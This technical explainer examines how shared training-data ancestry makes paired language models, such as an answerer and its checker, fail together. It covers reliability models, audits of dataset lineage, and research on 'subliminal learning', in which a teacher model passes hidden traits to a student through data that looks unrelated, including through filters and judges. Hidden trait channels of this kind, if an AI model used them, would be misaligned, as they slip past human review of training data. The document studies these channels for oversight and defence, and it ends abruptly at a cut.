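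The first link in the DR Tulu chain is less certain than any in the SmolLM3 chain because it is inferred from a default setting, which the developers could have changed to use another model. Logs from the original run would show which model they used. Without that evidence, a team using Claude Sonnet 3.7 to check DR Tulu's reports shouldn't assume that the two models learned from separate sources.

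### A few models do much of the work

Adhikesaven and colleagues counted how often each model served as a generator, rewriter, filter or *judge*, a model that grades answers. Five models led the count:

| Model | Uses |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 70 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 43 |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 36 |
| Qwen3-32B | 33 |
| GPT-4.1 | 32 |

Grouping models by family makes the concentration clearer. Through one-step links on the training side alone, Qwen models contributed to 167 other models and datasets, Llama models to 157, DeepSeek models to 81 and GPT-4 models to 65. These figures come from a graph that began with four releases, so they don't measure how much the whole field relies on each family.

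Suppose a team uses Nemotron 3 Super to check answers from Olmo 3. Ai2 used Qwen3-32B to grade some of Olmo 3's answers during training, and NVIDIA built the grader for Nemotron 3 Super from a larger Qwen3 model. The two Qwen3 models may judge answers differently, so this is weaker evidence of a common influence than a single grader would be. The team should still record the link, because a reader who compared only the organisations' names would think the models had no common influence.

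Replacing a model for licensing reasons can increase dependence on a single model family. Ai2 replaced Llama with Qwen3 to get more permissive terms for its mathematics data, but this also made Olmo 3 more dependent on the Qwen family, which already had the most links.

### What a generator, filter or judge can pass on

A generator passes on its style and its mistakes. If it consistently gets a step in a proof wrong, every model trained on its solutions may learn the wrong step. A filter mainly passes on preferences about what to keep, so two models trained on its selections may have gaps in the same subjects.

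A judge affects which answers a model learns to give. *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels* (Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues, 2026) lists biases that earlier studies found in judges, including a preference for longer answers, answers in a particular position, and text that resembles the judge's own. If the same judge grades two models' answers during training, it could therefore give high grades to long, confident but wrong answers from both, even if the models never saw the same question.

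### Subliminal learning

A generator can also pass on a trait that isn't visible in the text. Cloud, Le and colleagues reported this effect in 2025 and called it *subliminal learning*. Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, describe the usual experiment:

1. Instruct one model, the *teacher*, to love cats.
2. Have it continue thousands of number sequences, and discard any answers in the wrong format.
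3. Fine-tune a second model, the *student*, on those numbers.
4. Ask the student about its favourite animal.

The student can become more likely to say "cat" even though its training data contained only numbers. According to *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), Cloud's group found the effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, and also in Qwen2.5-7B.

Skills can pass between models in the same way. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a teacher model that counted letters with 97.6 per cent accuracy answered unrelated instructions from Alpaca. A student that started from the same model as the teacher learned from those answers and got better at counting letters, though it remained far less accurate than the teacher. A control student that learned from an ordinary copy's answers stayed at 26.6 per cent.

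One explanation is that many tiny signals add up. In *Subliminal Effects in Your Data* (2026), a set of lecture notes from MIT, Syla and Li compare how likely a model is to give response $r$ to prompt $p$ with and without a hidden instruction $s$, such as "you really love owls":

$$\log \Pr[r\mid p,s]-\log \Pr[r\mid p]\approx\langle v_s,\psi(p,r)\rangle$$

Here $v_s$ is the direction in which the instruction pushes the model, and $\psi(p,r)$ is a list of numbers representing the example. The right-hand side is positive if the example points partly in the owl direction. A number sequence from the owl-loving teacher usually does, but only slightly. Suppose the average push is 0.05 and the random variation between examples has a standard deviation of 1. The push is undetectable in one example, but over 10,000 independent examples it adds up to 500, while the random variation grows to only about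 100.

Researchers disagree about where the signal is. According to *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026), Schrodi and colleagues found it mainly in the rare positions where teachers with different traits would choose different tokens, and ignoring those positions in training removed most of the effect. But in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) replaced the teacher's sequences with random draws that matched only how often the teacher began with each number. This preserved 40 to 92 per cent of the effect in small Pythia models, which the research group EleutherAI released for studying training.

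### Does the student need the teacher's base model?

Cloud's group found no transfer when teacher and student had different base models. According to their theory, starting with the same weights helps because training the student on the teacher's output then moves the student's weights in a similar direction to the teacher's.

Later quantitative results mostly agree. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports an attempt to transfer preferences for cats, dogs and tigers between an OLMo model and a Qwen model. With an OLMo teacher, the Qwen student named each animal less often than before. With a Qwen teacher, the OLMo student's rate of naming "dog" rose only from 11.9 to 13.2 per cent, and its rate for "tiger" fell. In the letter-counting experiment, a Nemotron student of the Qwen teacher scored 9.5 per cent, compared with 9.3 per cent for its control.

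Tang and colleagues showed that the condition isn't absolute. They ran thousands of combinations of training settings and counted the students that named the target animal with a higher probability than any control student did:

| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median gain among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Pythia, same starting weights, training data in a different order | 47% | 6.0 |
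| Pythia, different starting weights and order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Same OLMo model | 86% | 9.6 |
| OLMo, different starting weights and pretraining corpus | 37% | 2.5 |
| One Pythia model and one OLMo model | 14% | 2.5 |

All of these counts are well above chance. The gains between different models were usually small, but the largest gain among Pythia models with different starting weights and data order was 61 points. The strongest results between these models often came after long training that also damaged the student's general language ability, so they may not be typical of ordinary fine-tuning.

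Tang and colleagues also had to train their own Pythia variants for the experiment, because the published variants that were supposed to have different starting weights turned out to have the same ones.

When the student learned from the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token, preferences passed between 26 of 30 pairs of different models. But those probabilities included the ones for animal names, and removing the names greatly reduced the effect in further tests. A text dataset doesn't contain such probabilities, so the number experiments are a better guide to what a dataset can transmit.

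Experiments with number sequences may still understate the risk from ordinary training data. Hu and colleagues cite work by Draganov and others in which traits passed between different models when the prompts covered a broad range of subjects, as most fine-tuning datasets do. Using a different base model gives some protection, but a team can't rely on it.

Transfer is most likely when a team fine-tunes both of its models from the generator's own base model. Removing suspicious words from the data may not prevent this, because the cat-loving teacher's numbers contain none. Hu and colleagues offer a partial test that searches for the instruction that would make the original model most likely to produce the dataset. It identified the right animal in 18 of 20 attempts, and it sometimes worked on datasets that had no effect on the student. But the test requires access to the model's internals,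 which rules out many commercial generators.

### Filters and judges as channels for hidden traits

A model can pass on a trait just by selecting training examples. In *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues (2026) started with an ordinary dataset in which each prompt has a preferred answer and a rejected one. For each pair, they calculated how much an instruction to reply in Spanish increased a model's preference for the preferred answer, and they kept the pairs with the largest increases. The selected examples were all in English, but a student model trained on them replied in Spanish. The effect also worked across model families, so a shared base model isn't always necessary when the data is selected this way.

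That result doesn't show that ordinary filters have the same effect. The researchers deliberately chose examples that pointed towards one behaviour, whereas a quality filter scores pages for something else. Its accidental biases might largely cancel out over millions of pages, or they might accumulate.

The evidence on judges is similarly limited. Magistrali and colleagues had a student write five number sequences for each prompt. They calculated how much more probability the judge assigned to each sequence when instructed to love a particular animal. They then trained the student to prefer the highest-scoring sequence over the lowest. The student's preference moved towards the judge's animal, most clearly for cats and lions. Each example carried only one bit of information from the judge, but the calculation had removed everything except the bias from the judge's scores, and the student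 and judge were copies of the same model.

In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Choi (2026) left the judge's full score in place, which is closer to normal practice. A student wrote invented words or numbers, and a judge that favoured one animal scored them. Kim and Choi compared each run with another whose judge favoured a different animal, and detected a transferred preference in 17 of 48 settings. The effects were small, and a fairly typical one changed the relative probability of the two animals' names by about 7 per cent. The student's freely written answers clearly changed in only two settings.

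The preference did not detectably transfer when the judge came from another model family or was larger, at about 8 billion parameters. These judges' scores still contained the preference, but it favoured different texts, which didn't move the student in the same direction. If this holds more widely, two unrelated students with the same judge may be less likely to pick up its hidden traits than its visible ones, such as a preference for long answers. But both studies relied mainly on the probability a judge gave to a text, whereas many judges write a grade or choose a winner.

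None of these experiments used an ordinary quality filter with no planted trait, or a chain as long as the one from Llama to SmolLM3. In that chain, a hidden trait would have to pass through a classifier trained only on ratings, and then through the selection of pages that Llama didn't write. To test whether one can, researchers could filter the same pool of pages with classifiers based on two unrelated models, train students on each selection, and compare the students' mistakes.

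## Estimating how shared ancestry affects joint failure

A team that finds a common ancestor still doesn't know how often its two models will fail together. Suppose both models descend from Alpaca, and one of Alpaca's 52,000 examples contains a false statement about a drug. How often users ask about that drug doesn't change the shared-root mass, but it does change how much harm the error does. The error is harmless if users never ask about the drug, but could cause more joint failures than everything else combined if they ask constantly.

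To estimate a failure rate from shared ancestry, the team needs to know how often affected inputs arrive and how often each model gets them wrong. Software engineers worked on a similar problem in the 1980s, when they studied how far to trust several programs that different people had written for the same job.

### The Eckhardt and Lee model

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed why separately written programs are unlikely to fail independently, even if the programmers never communicate. Many engineers had assumed independence. Suppose a very large number of teams each write a program to the same specification. For an input $x$, let $\theta(x)$ be the fraction of these programs that fail on it. If $X$ is an input drawn at random in proportion to how often each input occurs in use, a randomly chosen program fails with probability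 $p=E[\theta(X)]$.

Now choose two programs independently. On a given input $x$, both fail with probability $\theta(x)^2$. Averaging over all inputs gives

$$P(\text{both fail})=E[\theta^2]=p^2+\mathrm{Var}(\theta)$$

The $p^2$ term is the probability that both programs would fail if their failures were independent. The variance measures how much difficulty differs between inputs, and it can't be negative. It is zero only if every input that comes up is equally hard. Otherwise, one program's failure suggests that the input is hard, which makes the other program more likely to fail too.

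The same formula works for machine-learning models if $\theta(x)$ is the fraction of models that fail on $x$, among all those that a given dataset and training method could produce.

### A worked example

Suppose a team uses one model to answer questions and another to check the answers. Both inherited a label error that affects 1 per cent of the questions users ask. Each model fails on half of the affected questions and on 0.5 per cent of the others, and on any given question the two fail independently. Then

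$$p=0.01\times0.5+0.99\times0.005=0.00995$$

$$E[\theta^2]=0.01\times0.5^2+0.99\times0.005^2\approx0.00252$$

Each model fails on about 1 per cent of questions, and both fail on about 0.25 per cent, or one in 400. If their failures were independent, the team would expect both to fail on about one question in 10,000. The actual rate is about 25 times as high.

About 99 per cent of the joint failures are on affected questions, compared with half of each model's own failures. Someone who reviewed only the first model's mistakes could easily miss the problem.

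Whether this is a bad result depends on the measure. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) proposes "redundancy effectiveness", the fraction of the reliability gain expected under independence that a system actually achieves. The paper uses it for groups of three or five AI-written programs that vote, but the same fraction for this pair is

$$\frac{0.00995-0.00252}{0.00995-0.00010}\approx0.75$$

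The checker still provides three-quarters of the expected benefit, but the team would be badly wrong to promise its customers one joint failure in 10,000.

### Channels developed in different ways

Eckhardt and Lee assumed that both programs come from the same population, so an input is equally hard for both. Littlewood and Miller dropped this assumption in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*. If channels A and B have their own difficulty functions, a covariance replaces the variance:

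$$P(\text{both fail})=p_A\,p_B+\mathrm{Cov}(\theta_A,\theta_B)$$

The covariance is positive if the same inputs tend to be hard for both channels, and negative if the inputs that are hard for one tend to be easy for the other. Here are some variations on the worked example, with the other failure rates unchanged:

| Inherited errors | Both fail | Independence predicts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same error in both models, affecting 1% of questions | 0.252% | 0.0099% | 25 |
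| Same error in both models, affecting 0.01% of questions | 0.0050% | 0.0025% | 2 |
| Error in one model only, affecting 1% of questions | 0.0050% | 0.0050% | 1 |
| A different error in each model, each affecting a different 1% | 0.0075% | 0.0099% | 0.75 |

In the last row, each dataset is as bad as the shared one in the first row, but joint failures are about 34 times rarer. This is the best argument for using separate data. The second dataset doesn't have to be cleaner than the first to reduce joint failures, as long as its errors are in different places.

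Few teams could justify relying on a negative covariance. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, mention an experiment that produced one, but they call it contrived. They also warn that a very different second channel can be a bad choice if it is much less reliable. In the worked example, suppose the team retrained the checker on unrelated but poor data, and it then failed on 30 per cent of questions, whatever the subject. Both models would fail together on 0.30 per cent of questions, slightly more than when they shared the error.

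### Common data or common hard cases?

The 25-fold excess in the example would be the same if the 1 per cent of questions were simply hard, with no label error. For instance, two image models with entirely separate training data could both fail on blurred photographs. A high rate of joint failure is therefore weak evidence of common ancestry.

The variance can be divided into a part that separate data would remove and a part that it wouldn't. Let $\theta_D(x)$ be the chance that a model trained on dataset $D$ fails on $x$, and let $\theta(x)$ be the average of this over all the datasets that the same way of collecting data might have produced. If two models learn from separately collected datasets, both fail with probability $p^2+\mathrm{Var}(\theta)$, as before. If they learn from the same dataset, the probability is

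$$p^2+\mathrm{Var}_x\big(\theta(x)\big)+E_x\big[\mathrm{Var}_D(\theta_D(x))\big]$$

The last term is the effect of sharing the dataset. It is large when failure on an input depends on which dataset the model was trained on. A labeller's misclick contributes to this term because a second dataset probably wouldn't contain the same error. A popular misconception contributes mostly to the middle term because another group of labellers would probably share it. Collecting new data in the same way does little to correct misconceptions, but new labels from experts might help.

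### Programs with no common code

In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson tested how much dependence remains when people work separately. They had 27 students at two American universities each write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. The students were told not to discuss the work with each other, and each program had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million more tests and compared the results with those of a reference program.

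Six of the programs never failed, and the average failure rate was 0.07 per cent. But two or more programs failed on 1,255 of the tests, about ten times the roughly 126 expected if the programs had failed independently. On two tests, eight programs failed together.

The dependence varied greatly between pairs, so an average would have been a poor estimate for some of them. Two programs, one from each university, failed together on 325 tests, although their individual failure rates predict about 2 joint failures if the programs fail independently. Another pair failed together on 15 tests, close to the 11 predicted by independence.

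Some of the joint failures came from gaps in the student programmers' knowledge of geometry. To decide whether three points lie on a line, a program can check whether the angle they form is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one programmer forgot to check for 180. One of their programs failed 231 times because of this and another failed 37 times, always on tests that the first one also failed. The programmers could consult any reference book, so some may have shared a source, but Knight and Leveson attribute the mistakes they describe to misunderstandings rather than to the specification.

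Supporters of this kind of redundancy criticized the experiment, and in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused them of misrepresenting it. The two researchers had already acknowledged that a single small program might not be typical. According to Littlewood and colleagues, some groups of three programs that decided by majority vote were less reliable than the best individual programs, but such groups were on average ten times as reliable as single programs, so the result isn't an argument against redundancy.

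### Experiments that vary the training data

Few experiments change the overlap between two training sets and then count joint failures. Most of the relevant experiments use small image classifiers or tables of personal data, and many report something other than joint failures, such as how often two models disagree.

Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement*, came close to a direct test. They trained pairs of image classifiers on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and a set of house-number photographs. Some pairs learned from the same images and others from separate halves of the dataset. Their measurements of disagreement put a lower limit on joint failure. If each model has error rate $\varepsilon$ and both fail on a fraction $J$ of inputs, then exactly one fails on $2(\varepsilon-J)$. The models always disagree on those inputs, so if $d$ is the total rate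 of disagreement,

$$J\ge\varepsilon-\frac{d}{2}$$

With separate halves, the error rate was typically 0.9 to 1.0 times the rate of disagreement, which means that at least 44 to 50 per cent of each model's failures were joint. With the same images, the ratio was 1.0 to 1.3, and the corresponding limit is 50 to 62 per cent. For two models that each have an error rate of 10 per cent, independence would predict that only 10 per cent of failures are joint. Most of the dependence therefore seems to remain even when the models have no training images in common. (The true difference between the two settings could be larger or smaller, because these are only lower limits.)

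*Distributional Generalization* (2020) reports a similar pattern in image classifiers. Those trained on separate sets of images agreed with each other about as often as they agreed with the correct label. Suppose two such classifiers are each right half the time on a ten-class problem. If they failed independently and spread their wrong answers evenly, they would agree on about 28 per cent of images, but the observed pattern implies agreement on about 50 per cent.

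Neither experiment tested separate roots, however. The two halves of CIFAR-10 share a root source and labelling process, so an error that the original labellers made repeatedly would appear in both. The results are good evidence that avoiding record overlap isn't enough, but much weaker evidence about two datasets that different people collected from different places.

In *Picking on the Same Person*, Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022) compared shared and separate training data using loan records and US census data. They trained two or three models, either all on the same sample of people or each on its own sample of the same size. To calculate the ratio in the table above, they divided the observed rate at which all the models failed the same person by the rate expected if the failures were independent. They repeated this with four types of model, averaging 25 runs for each result.

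Sharing the sample usually increased joint failure, though in some cases it made no difference or reduced it. The difference between shared and separate samples shrank as the samples grew, as expected, since two large random samples from the same population are nearly equivalent. Average error rates were almost identical in the two settings, so a team that looked only at accuracy would have missed the difference in joint failure.

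This experiment probably understates the effect of inherited label errors. The models shared inputs but not labels, because they predicted different things about each person, such as employment and health insurance, so a wrong employment label could not have affected the insurance model. Two models that do the same job could inherit the same wrong labels, which is the case that matters most for a checker.

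The best evidence that training on separate data makes models' errors less similar comes from *No One Representation to Rule Them All* (Gontijo-Lopes, Dauphin and Cubuk, 2021), which compared a standard image model, ResNet-50, with dozens of others of similar accuracy. Models that differed only in their random starting weights made the most similar errors. Changing the training settings, the architecture, the training objective and finally the dataset made the errors progressively less similar. ResNet-50, trained on ImageNet, was right 76.5 per cent of the time, and ALIGN, trained on a much larger and differently collected dataset, 75.5 per cent. Combining their predictions raised accuracy to 83.4 per cent.

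The differences also depended on subject matter. ResNet-50 did better on nature pictures, while CLIP, another model trained on separately collected data, did better on human-made objects. Littlewood and Miller described this situation, in which different inputs are hard for each channel. But the models with the least similar errors tended to differ in both dataset and training objective, so the experiment can't show how much of the improvement came from the data alone.

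### The cost of dividing a dataset

A team with only one dataset might consider giving each model a different part of it. Researchers have tried a milder version of this with ensembles, which are groups of models whose predictions are combined. In *bagging*, each model gets a random sample drawn with replacement, so some examples appear several times and about 37 per cent don't appear at all. About 63 per cent of the distinct examples in one sample are still also in another.

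*Why M Heads are Better than One* (2015) found that bagging improved image classifiers less than starting each model with different random weights. Training on 63 per cent of the images without repeats caused a similar loss of accuracy, so the loss came mainly from the missing examples. *On Uniform, Bayesian, and PAC-Bayesian Deep Ensembles* (2024) also found that bagging produced worse ensembles in all its experiments.

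Complete separation didn't help much either in *Examining Redundancy in the Context of Safe Machine Learning* (2020), which split 60,000 training images into two halves. In one comparison, the networks trained on separate halves were right on 99.42 and 99.56 per cent of test images, and combining them gave 99.57 per cent, compared with 99.58 per cent for networks trained on all the images. The task may have been too easy to show a difference. Combined accuracy also isn't the same as joint failure, because a pair trained on separate halves can fail together less often and still be less accurate, since each model has learned from fewer examples.

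### Correlated errors in language models

Studies of language models cover far more models, but they compare finished products and don't control the training data. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (a different group from the makers of NEXUS), examined answers from two public leaderboards. They looked at questions that both models in a pair got wrong and counted how often the models chose the same wrong answer:

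| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected from random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |

These percentages leave out how often both models are wrong, so they are not joint failure rates. They matter most to a team that accepts an answer whenever its two models agree, since that check misses only identical mistakes. Random guessing is also a low baseline, because test writers deliberately include tempting wrong answers, and two people who had never read the same book might choose the same one.

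Kim and colleagues then looked for characteristics that predict agreement on errors. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, models from the same developer agreed about 7 percentage points more often, and models with the same architecture about 8 points more often. On Helm, two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed on errors about 13 points more often than two average models, while having the same developer added only 2 points. These results did not include training data as a characteristic, so its contribution is unknown. It could account for part of the effect of having the same developer, since companies tend to reuse their own data.

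One pair of models on Helm looks like a case of hidden ancestry. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 were both wrong on about 22 per cent of the questions, and they gave the same wrong answer on 99.87 per cent of those, differing on only about four. Kim and colleagues know of no publicly stated connection between the two models. A shared dataset alone would be unlikely to produce such close agreement, so one model may be a version of the other.

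Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, developed a measure called CAPA that corrects for accuracy. It builds on an older measure, error consistency:

$$k=\frac{c_{\text{obs}}-c_{\text{exp}}}{1-c_{\text{exp}}}$$

Here $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the fraction of questions on which two models are both right or both wrong, and $c_{\text{exp}}$ is the fraction expected if they were independent. CAPA also counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and uses the probability each model gives to each answer. Both measures are 0 for independent models and 1 for models that always match.

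A low $k$ can be misleading when models are reliable, so a team needs the joint failure rate as well as the similarity score. In the worked example, $k$ is only about 0.25, even though joint failures are 25 times as common as independence predicts. If two models each failed 30 per cent of the time, the same $k$ would mean that both failed on about 14 per cent of questions, only 1.6 times the 9 per cent that independence predicts.

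Goel and colleagues divided 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in its group. The more accurate models made more similar mistakes. Similarity was only slightly higher on harder questions, so question difficulty probably doesn't explain the trend.

Wrong answer keys might explain some of the joint failure. If the official answer to a question is wrong, two models that both give the right answer are scored as making the same mistake. As models improve, such questions make up a growing share of their remaining "errors". Efforts to relabel ImageNet's validation images show that even a very popular benchmark can need its answers corrected.

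Similar errors also make one model a worse judge of another. Goel and colleagues had nine models grade answers from 39 others without an answer key. Qwen2.5-72B judged 71 per cent of Qwen2.5-7B's answers correct, compared with 67 per cent of Llama-3.1-70B's, even though the Llama model was more accurate on a multiple-choice version of the test (51 per cent against 41). All nine judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. They acknowledge that this is a correlation. To show causation, they would need to make a model less similar to its judge without making it less capable.

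Choosing a checker from another company doesn't reliably prevent shared errors. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking* (2026) compared Qwen models of two sizes with a Gemma model from Google. Among pairs of different models, the larger Qwen model and the Gemma model made the most similar errors. Replacing a judge with a second-stage system improved accuracy by 10 points when their error consistency was 0.34, but by only 3 points when it was 0.65. This comparison covers only six arrangements of models.

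Models' forecasting errors would be somewhat correlated whatever their training data, because the outcomes are uncertain. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no questions and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors. The paper suggests overlapping training data as one explanation, but two models with nothing in common can also make matching errors. Suppose both give an event a sensible 60 per cent chance. Both forecasts will be 40 points too low if it happens and 60 points too high if it doesn't.

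### When shared data does little harm

Two channels with the same fault don't always fail together. In Knight and Leveson's experiment, four programmers made the same mistake of comparing the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves. The mistake caused between 71 and 206 failures in each program, but it made two or more programs fail on the same test only eight times. It mattered only in borderline cases, which usually arose on different inputs in different programs. Two models could likewise inherit the same slight error and answer different questions wrongly.

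Shared errors also do little damage if they are irrelevant to the task. Suppose two models that read invoices both learned from a web crawl full of false claims about astrology. Both models might get most of their training data from the crawl and learn from it what an invoice looks like, but the false claims would rarely affect a result.

A large common ancestor can even reduce joint failure. Bommasani and colleagues trained models to detect earrings and necklaces in photographs of celebrities. Some started from CLIP, which had already learned from a huge collection of web images, and others started from random weights. The models that started from random weights failed together more, although the researchers had expected the opposite. They suggest that these models picked up the same quirks because they had only the celebrity photographs to learn from. In a parallel experiment with text,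 models that kept all of a common model's weights unchanged failed together more than those that adjusted them, so the effect of sharing depends partly on how developers use the shared model.

### Measuring joint failure in a particular pair

Shared ancestry alone doesn't determine how often two models fail together, so a team should run both on the same labelled inputs and count the joint failures. With 10,000 questions, the pair in the worked example would fail together about 25 times, compared with about once if they were independent. The inputs should be typical of actual use, because a test set with too few affected questions would make the pair look safer than it is.

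Showing that a failure rate is very low requires a large test. By the standard calculation that Littlewood and colleagues describe, a system must handle about 4,600 inputs without a failure to give 99 per cent confidence that it fails less than once in 1,000. For less than once in 10,000, it must handle about 46,000. If two models each fail on 1 per cent of inputs and their failures are independent, both will fail on about one input in 10,000. To support that figure by testing instead of assuming independence, a team would need about 46,000 inputs with no joint failure.

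Unlabelled inputs are easier to obtain, and results from Jiang and colleagues suggest that a team could estimate each model's error rate from how often the models disagree on them. Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, warn that this estimate depends on the models' combined confidence matching their accuracy, and that the match can weaken as disagreement increases. Disagreement also can't reveal the most dangerous failures, in which both models give the same wrong answer.

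To estimate how much of the joint failure comes from a common ancestor, the team could retrain one model on separate data of similar size and quality and repeat the test. If retraining is too expensive, the team could compare the joint failure rate on questions that resemble the shared records with the rate on other questions of similar difficulty. The test labels also need an ancestry check. If they descend from the same source as the training data, the test will count both models as correct when they repeat an error inherited from that source.

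## Judging whether the records support a claim of separate sources

It takes tens of thousands of test inputs to prove that two models rarely fail together, so a team may prefer to argue that the models were trained on data from separate sources. Someone then has to decide whether the evidence supports that claim.

### The procedure

1. Write down exactly what the team claims. It has to pick one of the five meanings of "separate sources" and say whether the claim covers pretraining data or only fine-tuning data.
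2. Trace the ancestors of both models' training data, with the same method and the same effort on each side.
3. Compare the contents of the two datasets.
4. List every link that is still unresolved, and estimate how much data could have come through it.
5. Choose one of three verdicts: refuted, undecided, or supported to a stated depth.

Teams that claim separate sources sometimes mean only that the two models have different developers, which is a weaker claim because different developers can use the same outside sources. Adhikesaven and colleagues found that between 75 and 82 per cent of the links behind each of the four language models they studied came from outside the developer's organisation. If the claim covers pretraining, it will usually fail, because most language models learned from Common Crawl.

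The comparison in step 3 needs the files the developers used. NVIDIA's published data for one training stage of Nemotron 3 Super has placeholder rows where examples from DAPO-Math and Skywork-OR1 belong, and a separate script fetches the examples. Anyone who searched only the published file would miss both sources.

Step 4 is easy to skip because a finished trace looks complete. The list should include every dataset with no identifiable sources, which Li and colleagues call a "leaf", unless the assessor knows that it is a root source. It should also include vague descriptions such as "a collection of books gathered from websites", an example from Kim and colleagues, who made NEXUS.

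To refute a claim of separate root sources, the assessor needs a confirmed common ancestor, with evidence for every link from it to each model's training data. The assessor should also have some sign that material from the ancestor reached that data. For example, if one dataset merges an archive of exam questions with forum posts, and a second dataset takes only the forum posts from it, the exam archive is an ancestor of the second dataset in the graph but contributed nothing to it.

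"Supported to depth two" means the assessor resolved every link up to two steps back on both sides and found no common ancestor and no unexplained matches between the files. Anything in between is undecided, and I expect most honest audits to reach that result.

A claim can also include a numerical limit, for example that the shared-root mass is at most 0.10. Suppose the known mass is 0.04, and 3 per cent of one dataset and 5 per cent of the other have unknown origins. The true figure could be as high as 0.12, so the verdict is undecided. Tracing half of the unknown material on each side to unshared roots would lower the maximum to 0.08, which would support the claim if the estimated root shares are accurate.

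### How likely a search is to find a common ancestor

A confirmed common ancestor refutes a strict claim of separate sources, even if the tracer missed many other links. A search that finds no common ancestor is much harder to interpret, because its value depends on the tracer's recall (the share of real links it finds).

If the nearest common ancestor is three steps back on both sides, the tracer has to find six links. If the chance of finding each link is $r$, the chance of finding all six is $r^6$. The table uses two values of $r$, close to the scores of the NEXUS agent and the human lawyers.

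| Nearest common ancestor, on both sides | Links to find | $r=0.81$ | $r=0.65$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 step back | 2 | 66% | 42% |
| 2 steps back | 4 | 43% | 18% |
| 3 steps back | 6 | 28% | 8% |
| 4 steps back | 8 | 19% | 3% |

If an assessor initially gives such an ancestor a 50 per cent chance of existing, and a tracer that finds 81 per cent of links on average doesn't find one, that probability should fall only to 42 per cent. With a tracer that finds 65 per cent of links, it should fall to 48 per cent. A tracer would need to find more than 99 per cent of links to have a 95 per cent chance of finding the ancestor.

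The calculation assumes that only one route leads back from each dataset. If each dataset has a second route of the same length that shares no links with the first, the chance of success at 0.81 rises from 28 to 61 per cent.

The 28 per cent estimate also assumes that misses are independent, but some families of datasets are much better documented than others. If half of them have a recall of 0.97 per link and half 0.65, the average is still 0.81. The tracer would find the ancestor 83 per cent of the time in the first group and 8 per cent in the second. The overall rate, about 45 per cent, is higher than 28 per cent, but it overstates the chance for a team whose datasets are in the badly documented half.

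Finally, it uses the NEXUS scores as the recall for each link, but those scores cover whole lists of documented sources. The true recall for a link could be higher or lower.

An assessor can estimate recall by having two people trace the same datasets separately, a method ecologists use to count animals. If the first person finds 40 links, the second finds 36, and 30 are on both lists, the estimated total is 40 × 36 / 30 = 48. The first person's recall is then about 83 per cent and the second's 75 per cent, and together they found 46 of the estimated 48 links. This method overestimates recall if some links are hard for everyone to find, and it can't count links that nobody documented.

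Content matching improves the chance of finding a common ancestor because it compares the two final datasets directly and doesn't need the intermediate links. Suppose it has a 60 per cent chance of exposing the ancestor, whether or not the documents do. Combined with tracing at 0.81, the chance of finding the ancestor is $1-0.72\times0.40$, or about 71 per cent. If both searches find nothing, a 50 per cent prior probability of shared ancestry falls to about 22 per cent. That is still optimistic for some datasets, since a maker who rewrites every example and names no source can defeat both methods.

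### An audit of two text-screening models

In this example, an AI system answers students' questions on an education website. Two models screen each answer for false or dangerous statements before it appears. The first is SmolLM3, fine-tuned on UltraFeedback, a collection of questions with graded answers. The second is Olmo 3, fine-tuned on OpenHermes-2.5. The website and its models are hypothetical, but the datasets are real.

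The team says that its two models "learned from separate sources". When the assessor asks what this means, the team settles on the claim that the two fine-tuning datasets have no common root source and that no model shaped both.

The public records give these ancestors, among others:

| | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning dataset | UltraFeedback | OpenHermes-2.5 |
| One step back | UltraChat, ShareGPT, Evol-Instruct | GPT4-LLM, Platypus, ShareGPT, Evol-Instruct |
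| Two steps back | Alpaca, through Evol-Instruct | Alpaca, through GPT4-LLM |
| Three steps back | Self-Instruct's seed pairs | Self-Instruct's seed pairs |
| Model that shaped the data | GPT-4 | GPT-4 |

ShareGPT and Evol-Instruct appear on both sides, but the matching names aren't enough to establish a shared source, because several copies of ShareGPT are in circulation and "Evol-Instruct" could mean different releases. Going back one more step avoids this problem. The original Evol-Instruct data began with Alpaca's instructions, so Alpaca is an ancestor of UltraFeedback whichever release its makers used. The other side also traces back to Alpaca through GPT4-LLM, a route that doesn't involve Evol-Instruct.

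The assessor should then check whether UltraFeedback contains questions from Evol-Instruct and whether OpenHermes-2.5 contains questions from GPT4-LLM. The assessor should compare only the questions, because different models wrote the answers.

Tracing also shows that nearly all of TruthfulQA's questions are in UltraFeedback. The first model's score on TruthfulQA would therefore mean little, although the benchmark would otherwise be an obvious choice for testing a model that screens out false statements.

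If the search confirms both routes, the assessor might write:

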